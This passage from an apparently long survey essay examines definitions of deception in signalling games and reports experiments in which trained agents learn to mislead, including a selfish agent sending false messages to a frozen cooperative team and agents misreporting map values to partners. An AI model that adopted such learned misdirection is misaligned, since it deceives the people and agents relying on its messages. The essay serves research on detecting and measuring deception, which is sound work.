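| Skyrms's game | 1/3 to 1/2 | 10, 8 | 2, 10 | 2, 10 |
| Silence works best | 1/2 to 1/3 | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |
| Only two signals | 1/3 to 2/9 | 5, 0 | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |

The no-signal baseline gives the more sensible answer in the last two games, but it needs care in Skyrms's game, where it makes M1 appear to harm the male even though M1 improved his beliefs. Without a signal he would have gone to the water, which happens to be right for an amphibious female. Averaged over all three types, he earns 6.7 without signals, 8.7 with them and 10 if he knows everything, so listening is a gain of 2 against the no-signal baseline and a loss of 1.3 against the full-knowledge baseline. A claim that a signal harmed its listener therefore has to specify both the baseline and whether the comparison covers one round or the whole policy.

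*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) uses another comparison, counting a message as deceptive if the sender expects it to leave the listener further from the truth than some other available message would. In Skyrms's game, the only alternative to M1 is M2, which would convince the male that an amphibious female was aquatic, so M1 is the less misleading message. Sobel leaves payoffs out of the definition of deception and treats harm to the listener separately, as damage.

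### Fallis and Lewis's proposal and two rivals

Fallis and Lewis keep the conditions that the signal makes the listener's probabilities less accurate and that the sender benefits in a way that makes the misleading non-accidental. A signal can meet the second condition by being part of an equilibrium or by becoming more frequent through evolution or learning. Fallis and Lewis drop the requirement that the listener end up worse off, because people tell white lies for the listener's own good and harm to the listener does not help explain why a sender misleads. They do not offer a complete formula, since neither accuracy nor benefit has a single agreed measure.

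Their main example of deception at equilibrium is a variation on Skyrms's game. Terrestrial females send M1 with probability 7/9 and M2 with probability 2/9, amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females send M3. After M1, the male assigns probability 7/9 to the female being terrestrial and 2/9 to her being amphibious. He can expect to earn 7.8 on land and 8 on the beach, so he goes to the beach, as he also does after M2. An amphibious female who sends M1 lowers the probability he assigns to her true type from 1/3 to 2/9, and she earns the maximum of 10.

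The example shows that misleading signals can persist at equilibrium, but not that the sender uses them because they mislead. M2 would also have brought the male to the beach, and so would a single signal shared by both types, which misleads nobody. Fallis and Lewis acknowledge that the replicator dynamics would not change how common M1 is here. They reply that many equilibria of the game contain misleading signals, so it is no surprise that the players reach one. But an agent trained to this equilibrium would have learned to bring the listener to the beach, and the false beliefs would be incidental. In their game with only two signals, M1 spreads because the male mistakes the female's type, so that game is better evidence of deception.

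Peter Godfrey-Smith, in a 2011 review of Skyrms's book, defined deception in terms of stability. Some uses of a signal help maintain the arrangement between sender and listener. He counts a use as deceptive if it would undermine that arrangement by becoming more common, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. Fallis and Lewis test for this by raising the probability of sending the signal in a given state and checking whether the listener acquires a better response to it.

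They argue that the test gives both false negatives and false positives. In the game with only two signals, amphibious females can send M1 every time and land is still as good a response as any, so the test misses the deception. In the variation on Skyrms's game, an amphibious female's M2 is informative, since it raises the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 7/9. But if she sends it in more than 8/9 of her rounds, the male becomes confident enough to choose the water, and M2 no longer brings him to the beach. The test would therefore class M2 as deceptive, even though it is honest, because sending it too often would undermine it.

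McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, defines deception by comparing one sender with the population. He assumes that the listener knows only how senders use a signal on average. A sender misuses the signal if, given that it came from this sender, the true state is more probable than the listener thinks and some false state is less probable. Misuse counts as deception if it also meets Skyrms's conditions on payoffs. The definition fits a swindler who says "I love you" among people who mostly mean it.

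Fallis and Lewis object that if every sender misleads in the same way, as all amphibious females might in the game with two signals, no sender departs from the average, so none misuses a signal. They also give a case in which misuse informs the listener. Suppose that M1 from the population moves a listener from equal thirds to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), and that one sender always sends M1 in S1 and S2 and never in S3. When this sender sends M1 in S1, its own pattern of use gives the true state probability 1/2 and S3 probability 0, while the listener gives them 2/5 and 1/5. This counts as misuse, even though the signal raised the listener's belief in the true state from 1/3 to 2/5. Both objections are sound, but the first concerns a listener who knows what senders do, and McWhirter's definition is most useful for listeners who don't.

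### Deceptive signals in a fair code

The philosopher Manolo Martínez objects to judging signals one at a time. Martínez's *Deception as Cooperation* (2019) treats the sender and the listener as jointly running a communication channel whose inputs are states and whose outputs are acts. It analyses this channel with rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with imperfect copies, such as compressed audio. Distortion measures how bad a given output is for a given input. The rate, in bits, measures how much the output depends on the input. The theory gives the lowest rate at which average distortion can stay below a chosen limit.

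In a signalling game, the distortion is defined by the payoffs. The best payoff in the table has a distortion of 0, the worst has a distortion of 1, and the rest fall in between. If there are three equally likely states and both players want the act that matches the state, guessing gives an average distortion of 2/3 at a rate of zero, while perfect matching needs a rate of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. When the players' interests differ, each player has its own distortion, and some pairs of distortion targets cannot be met however high the rate is.

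For Skyrms's game, the best attainable pairs lie on a straight line. The equilibrium with M1 is at one end, where the sender's distortion is 0 and the listener's is 0.133. An equilibrium that is best for the listener is at the other end, with distortions of 0.533 and 0. Martínez examines the midpoint, where each player makes half of the possible concession. Terrestrial females get the beach 70% of the time and land otherwise, and amphibious females get the beach 30% of the time and the water otherwise. If each act has its own signal, the signal for the beach gives the male probabilities of (0.7, 0.3, 0). When an amphibious female sends it, the probability he gives to her true type falls from 0.33 to 0.3, she earns 10 instead of 2, and he earns 8 instead of 10. A code that a neutral designer might choose as fair thus contains a signal that is deceptive by Skyrms's definition and misleading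 by Fallis and Lewis's standard.

Martínez concludes only that the definition is a poor basis for describing the sender as manipulating the listener, not that it is wrong. The listener also has power, because it can refuse to perform the acts the sender wants. If the equilibrium that favours the sender counts as manipulation by the sender, the one that favours the listener should count as manipulation by the listener.

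Two features of the example limit what follows from it. First, the fair code is not an equilibrium, since a terrestrial female who has to accept land 30% of the time could send the beach signal and earn 10 instead of 2. Agents trained separately, each on its own reward, would tend to abandon it. Second, a code can be fair without the misleading signal. If both types use the beach signal half the time, and aquatic females have their own signal, both players earn the same averages as in Martínez's code and no signal lowers the probability of the truth. The example is therefore a stronger objection to Skyrms's definition, which would still count the beach signal as deceptive, than to Fallis and Lewis's.

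Zack M. Davis, in *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* (2021), accepts the mathematics but would still call a single signal deceptive even though it belongs to a shared code. Davis compares signals to maps and distinguishes maps optimised to reflect the territory from maps optimised to control other agents' decisions. One example is a health agency that advises the public not to wear masks so that doctors can have them. If signals only connect states to acts, the advice may be a good use of the channel, and it looks dishonest only to people who expect it to describe how to avoid disease. Davis's distinction is close to the question of why a sender learned its policy, but Davis gives no procedure for telling the two kinds of map apart.

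### Mimicry after listeners adjust

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Biologists treat this as a standard case of deception, but the flash may no longer mislead the males once their responses have adjusted to the mimics.

In an earlier essay, *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, Davis works through an example with invented species. An area contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so an approaching firefly that sees a flash can be certain a mate is there. The first predator to copy the flash lowers the firefly's probability for the truth, a predator, from 1/6 to 0. Once predators always flash too, a firefly with correct probabilities that sees a flash assigns 2/3 to a mate and 1/3 to a predator. A predator's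 flash then doubles the probability of the truth, from 1/6 to 1/3. It rules out an empty area and leaves the ratio of mates to predators unchanged, like the empty cup in the shell game.

Fallis and Lewis accepted the consequence in 2019, writing that at equilibrium the predator's flash is sneaky but neither misleading nor deceptive. A commenter on Davis's essay gave a case in which that is hard to accept. A seeker is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Everybody knows that two thirds of witnesses help and one third hinder by naming the opposite direction. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's probability for the north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but the probability for the south rises to 2/3, so the seeker sets off directly away from the object. The seeker's beliefs became more accurate by the logarithmic rule but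 less accurate by the Brier rule. Whether a successful lie counts as misleading can therefore depend on the choice of measure, which is unsettled.

Other philosophers judge deception by what the signal means, which can differ from the probabilities it conveys. In Skyrms and Barrett's *Propositional content in signals* (2019), a signal takes its meaning from situations in which sender and listener have a common interest. The flash means "I am a *Photinus* female ready to mate" because mates use it that way, and it is still false when a predator sends it, however well the males have adjusted. Jonathan Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, takes the meaning from the nearest equilibrium in which each state has its own signal. In *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), Fallis and Lewis changed their minds about mimicry and offered their own account of meaning,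 on which the male is misled.

Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, move further from signalling games. They define a trait as deceptive if its function is to make the listener represent something false by partly copying something else. Hiding the truth does not count, because it only prevents a true representation. They argue that signalling games leave out what the listener represents. In a double bluff, for example, a speaker whom nobody trusts gives a true warning that a road is dangerous, so that the listener will think it safe. Their definition does not require the sender to benefit in each case, but a function does require a history of selection, learning or intention that explains why the trait is there. For a trained policy, that history is its training.

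Skyrms and Barrett also simulated how a sender might learn to lie. Their model is based on capuchin monkeys, which sometimes give false alarm calls to scare others away from food. A sender and a listener first learned an alarm code by simple reinforcement, in which each success made the choice behind it more likely. Predators were present half the time. After a million rounds, the sender became able to replace its usual signal with the alarm, and to recognise when there was no predator and a chance to steal food. These chances arose in a quarter of rounds, and the sender received a double reward if the listener fled. Over another million rounds, the sender typically learned to lie when it had such a chance, with a success rate of about 0.9, and the alarm usually kept its meaning. If chances to lie were much more common, the lies destroyed the code.

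In this model, a false alarm misleads even a listener that knows exactly how often the sender lies. If the sender gives the alarm whenever there is a predator and whenever it can steal, two thirds of alarms are true. Each false alarm therefore lowers the listener's probability of safety from 1/2 to 1/3, and fleeing is still the better choice. The firefly's flash differs because it also rules out an empty area, which had a prior probability of 1/2. So whether a false signal still misleads listeners that have adjusted to the lying depends on what other information it carries, and the same issue arises with bluffing at equilibrium in poker. The sender's reason for lying is also clear in the simulation, because a lie earned a reward only if the listener fled.

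### Whose probabilities?

In nearly all these calculations, the listener's probabilities come from the sender's actual policy. Fallis and Lewis assume that the listener responds optimally to that policy, as if the listener knew it, and argue that evolution or learning should produce this response in the long run. A listener in a reinforcement-learning experiment may have a quite different model of the sender, based on older versions of it or on other senders.

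The runner-and-guard game shows how much this matters. The guard has learned from runners that stepped towards the prize 85% of the time. The prize is on the right, and a runner steps left. If the runner is the coin collector, which always steps left, its actual policy implies a probability of 0.5 that the prize is on the right. If it is the misdirector, which always steps away from the prize, its policy implies a probability of 1. By these probabilities, neither runner ever misinforms the guard, and the misdirector's step reveals exactly where the prize is. The guard's own model gives 0.15 in both cases, so by that measure both runners misinform it. McWhirter's definition has the advantage of using both sets of probabilities, since it compares what the signal means from this sender with what the listener takes it to mean.

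The guard's model would eventually become accurate if the runner's policy stayed fixed, but in training both policies keep changing. *When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) analyses a game in which a sender reports a coin toss and profits only if the listener gets it wrong. Lying spreads while most listeners believe the report, and once most senders lie, belief declines. In a very large population, the proportions of liars and believers cycle indefinitely. In finite populations, where players only copy more successful players in the same role, the cycles end when all senders share one strategy and all listeners share another. Every sender may then be lying and every listener believing, with no disbeliever left to copy.

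An experimenter can estimate the probabilities implied by a sender's policy by counting how often each signal occurs in each state, as Mitri and colleagues did to calculate the information in their robots' lights. The listener's model requires a different measurement, such as showing the guard a step to the left and recording which door it chooses, because the counts alone would make the misdirector look like the most honest runner in the game.

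## Messages between agents with conflicting interests

A runner's first step moves it towards one of the doors whether or not the guard is watching, so the step may have a purpose other than signalling. Researchers can rule out other purposes by giving agents a separate channel whose messages do nothing except reach another agent. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk if sending them carries no penalty and commits the sender to nothing.

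In research on emergent communication, symbols acquire their meaning through training, like the signals in David Lewis's games. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a typical game. The sender sees pictures of a dog and a car, one of them marked, and sends one symbol from a fixed alphabet. The listener sees both pictures without the mark and picks one, and both agents earn a reward if it picks the marked one. If a symbol happens to lead the listener to the car when the car is marked, the reward makes the sender more likely to use that symbol for cars and the listener more likely to pick a car when it receives that symbol.

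These partners want the same thing. If their interests conflicted, the sender might learn to mislead through the same trial and error, but the listener might also learn to ignore the messages.

### Signalling and listening

Most early papers inferred that agents were communicating from a rise in reward after adding a channel, or from a visible pattern in the messages. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that messages can have such a pattern even when the agents are not communicating. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if at least one message makes it behave differently than an empty one would.

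Speaker consistency is a measure of signalling:

SC = Σ p(a, m) ln [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ].

Here m is an agent's message, a is the same agent's next action, and the sum runs over all pairs of m and a. The result is zero if the message doesn't help predict the action. If an agent sends two messages equally often and always follows each with a different action, the result is ln 2, or about 0.69.

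Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula with the listener's action in place of the sender's. Because it pools all games before counting, it can miss a listener's use of messages. Suppose the sender always announces its next move truthfully and the listener always picks the best reply. If the payoffs change from game to game, the best reply to the same announcement changes too. Over many games, each action follows each message equally often, so the measure is zero even though the listener relies completely on the messages.

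Lowe and colleagues therefore proposed the causal influence of communication (CIC), which an experimenter calculates as follows:

1. Generate a new game and fix what each agent observes.
2. Read from the sender's policy the probability p(m) of each message in this game.
3. Feed every possible message to the listener in turn, leaving the rest of its input unchanged, and record the probability p(a | m) of each action.
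4. Average over the messages to get p(a) = Σ p(m) p(a | m).
5. Compute Σ p(m) p(a | m) ln [ p(a | m) / p(a) ] over all messages and actions, and average the result over many games.

In the third step, the intervention, the experimenter chooses the message, so a link between message and action can't come from something both agents saw. Suppose a runner is equally likely to send either of two symbols, and the guard goes left 90% of the time after the first and 10% of the time after the second. The influence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. It would be zero if the guard went left half the time after either symbol.

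Because the measure weights messages by p(m), it is zero if the sender is certain to send one particular message in each game, even when the listener's action depends entirely on the message it receives. In that case, p(a) equals p(a | m) for the message sent. Giving all messages equal weight avoids this problem.

### Messages that nobody used

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on matrix games, where each agent picks an action and a table gives both payoffs. The agents had 2, 4 or 8 actions each, and before acting they exchanged symbols from a set of 4, 6 or 10. Their interests only partly overlapped. When the table stayed the same throughout training, no communication developed, because each agent could adapt to the other's habits. When the experimenters drew new payoffs for every round, speaker consistency rose. In the smallest games it reached 0.19, against 0.001 for random messages.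 In one pair that they plotted, an agent clearly signalled what it would do next.

The listeners took almost no notice. In 89% of the smallest games, and in 99.9% of the largest, causal influence lay within 2% of its minimum. (The published values have a minimum of 1.386 for four messages, where the formula would give zero, so only the excess matters. In the smallest games it averaged 0.02.)

In another test, which does not depend on that measure, the experimenters retrained the agents but replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived, so that what the sender transmitted could not affect anyone. In a second version they left the part of the network that produces messages untrained, and in a third they used separate networks for messages and actions.

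| Training | SC, 2 actions | SC, 4 actions | SC, 8 actions | Reward, 2 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 |
| Message output untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 |

Scrambling the messages changed neither the consistency nor the reward, so the correlation had not developed because it was useful. It came from the network's design, in which messages and actions had separate outputs but shared the layers beneath them. Training the network to choose good actions made the shared layers sort games by the action each called for. Any output computed from those layers will tend to produce different symbols for different actions, even if the output's own weights are random. When messages and actions had separate networks, most of the correlation disappeared.

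The listeners had little to gain from the messages. Both agents could see both sets of payoffs, and a network trained to predict an opponent's action did about as well without the opponent's message. A sender with private information would have had more to reveal. The agents ignored informative messages, so their channel was not in what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, where messages are uncorrelated with anything. Garrido-Merchán equates such an equilibrium with a channel that agents ignore. An observer who tabulated only the messages might have found a round in which an agent announced one action and took another, and called it a lie, though nobody was being deceived.

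### From influence to misdirection

A listener that does respond may have been helped rather than deceived. Suppose two runners use the same two symbols, but one always sends the first symbol when the prize is on the left, and the other always sends it when the prize is on the right. The guard goes left on the first symbol and right on the second, so the first runner leads it to the prize and the second leads it away. Yet speaker consistency is ln 2 for both runners, and the guard responds to each symbol in the same way whichever runner sends it. Like the information index for the robots' lights, these measures show how strongly two things are linked, but not whether the listener is led towards the truth.

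To show misdirection, an experimenter has to establish what the symbol meant to the listener before the suspect message arrived, and then whether the message moved the listener's belief towards the truth or away from it. Skyrms's account of misinformation is based on this second question. The experimenter also has to compare the results with those from a silenced channel, to find out whether the messages, rather than the sender's other behaviour, changed the agents' rewards.

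Silencing a channel after training can mislead, because a network that has always received messages may fail when they are replaced with zeros, even if they contained nothing useful. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend training from scratch with and without communication. Lazaridou and Baroni add that a channel enlarges the network, and the extra capacity may itself help learning. A fair control keeps the channel but fills it with a fixed dummy symbol from the start. For language models, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) treats the strategic content of a message, the presence of any text and the attribution of the message as separate hypotheses. The experimenter must also impose the silence, because a sender that can choose to stay quiet may use silence as a signal.

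### Bargaining over peppers and cherries

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues used such a control in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018). Two agents had to divide a pool of up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each agent had private values from 0 to 10 for the three kinds of item. They took turns proposing a division until one accepted the other's latest proposal. If neither accepted within a limit that varied at random between 4 and 10 turns, both got nothing.

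One channel showed each agent the other's binding proposals. The second, the linguistic channel, carried non-binding strings of arbitrary symbols. When only the linguistic channel was open, the agents could not see each other's proposals, which still determined the outcome, so an agent could have promised one thing and proposed another.

Selfish agents, each trained on its own reward, did not use this opportunity. Their messages mostly repeated a single symbol. They achieved 77% of the highest possible joint reward with no channel, 75% with the linguistic channel and 87% with both channels. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards achieved 95% with no channel and 99% with the linguistic channel.

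Cao and colleagues also trained a separate network to guess the agents' private values from the messages. For selfish pairs, it guessed the first agent's values correctly 21% of the time and the second's 25% of the time, against 20% by chance. For cooperative pairs, it was correct 26% and 81% of the time, because the second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener. The network could predict the accepted division in 94% of cases for selfish pairs, but this is not evidence of communication. It did equally well without the messages, because those agents proposed taking everything on every turn.

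In a further experiment, a selfish agent trained with a community of ten, five of them cooperative. With only the linguistic channel open, it earned all the reward it could from the cooperative members. Only a different community, in which the fixed agent was also cooperative, used this channel to convey information. The selfish agent evidently needed no misleading messages to exploit its cooperative partners, who were trained to value its reward as much as their own.

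Cao and colleagues concluded that cooperation seems necessary for a language to emerge, though they suspected that repeated games might change this by letting agents punish a broken promise. Agents that start with a language can benefit from talking even when their interests conflict. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating language models, several turns of free conversation raised joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2% under the most competitive conditions. The conversation helped the pair, but either agent may still have misled the other.

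### How much conflict leaves room for a code

Selfish bargainers may have failed to communicate because their interests conflicted too much, or because their game gave one of them no reason to listen. In *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), Noukhovitch and colleagues built a game in which they could adjust the level of conflict. The sender has a target on a circle, and the listener's target lies at a fixed angle from it. The sender transmits a symbol, the listener picks a point, and each agent's loss is the angular distance from that point to its own target. The angle between the targets ranges from 0°, where the agents' interests agree completely, to 180°, where one agent gains exactly what the other loses.

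Without information, the listener's point is on average 90° from each target, so the two agents' losses add up to 180°. The lowest total any code can achieve is b, the angle between the targets, which requires the listener's point to be on the shorter arc between them. Communication can therefore reduce the total loss by up to 180° − b. But the listener's own loss is lowest at its own target. If it learns exactly where that target is and goes there, the sender's loss is b, so when b exceeds 90° the sender would have done better on average to reveal nothing.

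In the experiments, communication declined as the conflict grew and was negligible from 120° upward. Noukhovitch and colleagues distinguish communication, which benefits both agents, from manipulation, which benefits one at the other's expense. Either agent can be manipulated in this sense. A sender that loses more than 90° has revealed too much but has not been deceived. A listener that loses more than 90° would do better to ignore the messages, which suggests that it is relying on an outdated interpretation of the sender's code.

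They also returned to the negotiation game, where they could not reproduce the earlier result for the linguistic channel. The agent that moved first learned to mask its proposals, which is concealment. When they changed the game so that both agents benefited from communication, selfish agents did communicate. Few others have pursued the question, and the survey *Emergent Language* (2024) found only one study of fully competitive agents.

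*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) analyzes a related game theoretically. A sender observes a number x between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a listener, who then chooses a number y. The listener wants y to equal x, and the sender wants it to equal x + b. The sender learns by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each message earns for each value of x. The listener always knows the sender's current policy and chooses the average of the x values that could have led to the message.

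When b is zero, learning leads the agents away from babbling. In simulations with 21 states, they gained at least 98% of what they would have gained from full honesty, although they never quite became fully honest. The sender's occasional random experiments make the listener cautious, and the sender learns to exaggerate in response. When b is positive, Calvano and colleagues proved that no policy is stable. In simulations, the sender typically used one message for all the high states and a nearly complete but constantly changing code for the low ones. Both agents still received higher rewards than in the best equilibrium of the classical model. The conflict of interest kept the code changing, but the messages remained informative, at least with a listener that always keeps up with the sender's changes.

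### One selfish agent in a cooperating team

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied listeners that do not adapt while a speaker learns. They first trained a cooperative team whose members sent each other lists of numbers summarising what they had observed. Then they froze the team's policies, replaced one member with a new agent, and trained that agent to maximise only its own reward. The remaining members continued to interpret and rely on messages as they had learned to do in the cooperative team.

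The team faced three tasks in a grid world. In two of them, six agents competed to be the first to enter each free cell, either throughout a maze or only in its right half. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without any two occupying the same cell. The table gives average returns, with the team's averaged over the cooperative agents.

| Task | Selfish agent: silent / sending | Team: selfish agent silent / sending | After the team retrained: selfish agent / team |
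|---|---|---|---|
| Whole maze | 45.5 / 103.7 | 58.6 / 45.6 | 32.9 / 60.8 |
| Right half | 27.6 / 90.9 | 47.5 / 34.8 | 10.4 / 50.8 |
| Own goals | 17.8 / 37.7 | 28.0 / 8.9 | 5.6 / 27.1 |

Sending messages raised the selfish agent's return by between 112% and 229%. Comparing it with a silent selfish agent separates the harm done by messages from the harm done by greed and missing information. In the whole maze, the average was 67.1 for a fully cooperative team, 58.6 with a silent selfish member, and 45.6 with a selfish member that sent messages. In the task with individual goals, the corresponding averages were 29.1, 28.0 and 8.9, so almost all the damage came from the messages.

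Blumenkamp and Prorok trained an interpreter, a network that reconstructs what an agent observed from the numbers it sent. They trained it on the cooperative agents, so it learned what the messages meant to the team. It decoded cooperative messages into accurate maps and the selfish agent's messages into false ones, with cells wrongly marked as visited or a goal in the wrong place. Another interpreter decoded the information each agent had assembled from everybody's messages. In the examples they show, the selfish agent's messages distorted its teammates' estimates of which areas the team had covered. This comes much closer to measuring belief than anything in the experiments on robots or physical deception, though pictures of examples do not show the average error.

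The training rule offers unusually direct evidence of why the agent learned these messages. In symbols, the selfish agent n follows

gⁿ = E[ Σⱼ ∇ log πʲ(aʲ | z) Aⁿ(s) ],

where the sum runs over all the agents, πʲ(aʲ | z) is the probability of agent j's action given what the agents observe, and Aⁿ measures how much better than expected things went for the selfish agent. The gradient is taken only over the selfish agent's own parameters. These can change a teammate's action only through messages, so the rule strengthens whatever messages made teammates act in ways that suited the sender. Nobody rewarded it for harming the others. It simply ignored their rewards.

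The selfish agent's messages may still be partly explained without deception. The component that encodes them also feeds the agent's own choice of moves, so its code could have drifted as the agent learned to navigate for itself. The interpreter and the team might be unable to tell such a private code from a lie. But another experiment counts against this explanation. When Blumenkamp and Prorok gave the selfish agent a separate half of the maze, where it competed with nobody, its messages made no difference to anyone's return. If drift alone had garbled the code, the team's return should probably have fallen there too.

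A comparison with random messages would also show how much of the damage depended on message content. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) includes an attacker that sends random messages and one trained to send whatever most reduces the victim's reward. Because the trained attacker is hostile by design, it can't show whether selfishness alone would have led to the same messages.

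The selfish agent kept its advantage only while the cooperative agents' policies were fixed. Once they resumed training, they recovered most or nearly all of their losses, and the selfish agent earned less on average than a selfish agent that did not communicate had earned. The selfish agent's own policy stayed fixed during this retraining, so the experiment does not show whether it would have found new ways to mislead them.

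### False messages in a code without a dictionary

If a symbol's meaning is defined only by how its sender currently uses it, a consistent liar counts as honest, as the misdirector did when judged by its own policy. A message can be called false only if its meaning was set independently of that message.

The shifting code of Calvano and colleagues shows how quickly a message's meaning can change. Suppose there are eleven states from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the sender has a bias of 0.1, and it uses message B only for state 0.5. In state 0.4, the sender wants the listener to choose 0.5, so it learns to send B there too. That message is false under the old code, but a listener that knows the new policy takes B to mean 0.4 or 0.5 and chooses 0.45. The sender gains a little, and the listener still knows far more than it would without a message. In state 0.5, the sender wants 0.6, so it now does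 better by switching to the next message up. B then means only 0.4, so sending it in state 0.4 is no longer an exaggeration.

In the cooperating team, by contrast, the other members kept the meaning of messages fixed. They still used the old code with one another, and their frozen policies still interpreted every message by it. The code's meaning came only from its use, but because the others' use was settled, a message from the selfish agent could still be false. Skyrms and Barrett's simulated monkeys also had a signal with a settled meaning, but they got it by learning an honest alarm before one of them had a chance to exploit it.

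Researchers can still misinterpret the messages. Lazaridou and Baroni describe an experiment in which agents learned to communicate about photographs of about 500 kinds of object. When the experimenters replaced the photographs with random visual noise, the agents communicated nearly as well, so their symbols had probably never stood for objects such as dogs or cars. A researcher who assumed that a symbol meant "car" would have counted some messages as false even though no listener took them to be about cars.

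Recent experiments often avoid the problem by using messages with fixed meanings. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an agent joins a team of people answering questions, predicts the reward for proposing a right or a wrong answer, and proposes whichever has the higher predicted reward. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent tells another how much the cells on a map are worth, and the experimenters compare its reports with the true values. Misreports usually gave a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2, which steered the partner towards poorer cells and left better ones for the sender. False messages are easy to identify in both cases, but neither experiment shows how a sender might learn to lie in a code of its own.

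*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) describes a game that could be adapted to test for learned deception. A teacher and a student first see the same series of numbers while the teacher sends a symbol for each. The teacher then sees a number hidden from the student and sends a symbol so that the student can identify it. The code can change every episode, but by the last step both agents have seen what the symbols mean. If the teacher had taught one symbol for 3 and then sent it for 5, the message would be false under the code it had just taught. In the published experiments both agents shared one reward, so the teacher had no incentive to mislead the student. An experimenter could reward the teacher for the student's mistakes in a random half of the episodes, without revealing to the student which ones, and compare the results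 with those of teachers whose final symbol never reaches the student.

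## Bluffing in poker and Stratego

A bet in poker is a signal with no agreed meaning, like the symbols that trained agents send each other, but it also increases the amount at stake. A player who bluffs bets on a weak hand, hoping that an opponent with a better one will fold. Experienced opponents expect this and know roughly how often it happens, which makes bluffing a hard case for any definition of deception.

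### A game with one bet

Two players each put one chip in the pot. The bettor receives a king or a jack with equal probability and keeps it hidden. The caller always holds a queen, which beats the jack and loses to the king. If the bettor checks, the players compare cards and the winner gains one chip. If the bettor bets another chip, the caller can fold and lose one chip, or match the bet and compare cards. The winner then gains two chips.

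A bettor with a king should always bet. Let b be the probability of betting with a jack. After a bet, Bayes' rule gives the caller's belief that the card is a jack:

q = b / (1 + b).

Folding earns the caller −1, and calling earns 2q − 2(1 − q) = 4q − 2 on average. The two are equal when q = 1/4, so b = 1/3. If the bettor bluffed less often, the caller should fold to every bet, and the bettor would then do better by bluffing with every jack. If the bettor bluffed more often, the caller should always call, and the bettor would then do better by checking with every jack. By the same reasoning, the caller must call with probability 2/3, so that bluffing and checking with a jack both earn the bettor −1 on average.

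In 18 typical deals, the bettor gets nine kings and nine jacks, and bets with all the kings and three of the jacks. The caller calls six of the kings and two of the bluffs. It loses 15 chips to the kings and 1 to the bluff it folds to. It wins 4 chips from the bluffs it calls and 6 when the bettor checks the other jacks. Its net loss is 6 chips, or 1/3 of a chip per deal. The caller knows that one bet in four is a bluff, but it still folds a winning hand once.

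Each bluff lowers the probability the caller assigns to the opponent's actual card from 1/2 to 1/4. When a jack checks, that probability rises to 1. Its average over all deals is 3/4.

When the bet is B chips, the bettor bluffs with B / (B + 2) of their jacks, and the caller folds to the same fraction of bets.

| Size of bet | Jacks that bluff | Belief in jack after a bet | Bets the caller folds to |
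|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.25 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.33 | 50% |
| 8 | 80% | 0.44 | 80% |

The largest bluffs succeed most often and change the caller's belief least. The change still matters, because a caller whose belief stayed at 0.5 would break even by calling and should therefore call a bet of any size.

Kuhn poker, a standard model of bluffing, deals each player one card from a king, a queen and a jack. In one of its equilibria, the first player always opens with a bet on a king, bets on a jack a third of the time, and never bets on a queen. If the caller has the queen, the probabilities are those of the game above, and a bluff with the jack misleads the caller. A caller with the king knows that the first player has the queen or the jack. Because the first player never bets on a queen, the same bluff raises this caller's probability for the jack from 1/2 to 1.

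### Does an expected bluff deceive?

One side of the dispute holds that nobody is deceived at equilibrium. The caller correctly estimates the probability that a bet is a bluff, and does equally well by folding or calling. Bluffing with the jack earns the bettor an average of −1, the same as checking. But the bluffs raise the bettor's average earnings with a king from 1 to 5/3, because the caller would fold to every bet if the bettor never bluffed. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines non-deceptive play as following a fixed mixed strategy that everybody knows, and treats the randomness as unpredictability, not deception.

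Fallis and Lewis hold that deception in poker should be possible even when players expect it. In the game with one bet, a bluff makes the caller's probabilities less accurate by every reasonable measure, since there are only two possible cards. The bet does not rule out either card, unlike the firefly's flash at equilibrium, which ruled out an empty area.

The two sides disagree partly because one is describing a whole policy and the other a single hand. Training also gives some support to Fallis and Lewis. Betting with a jack earns more than checking only while the caller folds more than a third of the time, and the caller folds only because a bet makes a king seem more likely. So an agent in this game learns to bluff because of how betting affects the caller's beliefs, even though a bluff earns no more than a check at equilibrium.

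Sobel separates three ideas that are easy to confuse in this argument. A message is a lie if it has an accepted meaning and the sender believes that meaning to be false. A bet has no accepted meaning, so a bluff made by betting is not a lie. For deception, Sobel compares the message with others the sender could have sent, as described earlier. In exact terms, a message m is deceptive in a given state if there is another message n such that

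belief after m = p × (belief after n) + (1 − p) × (a belief that rules out the truth),

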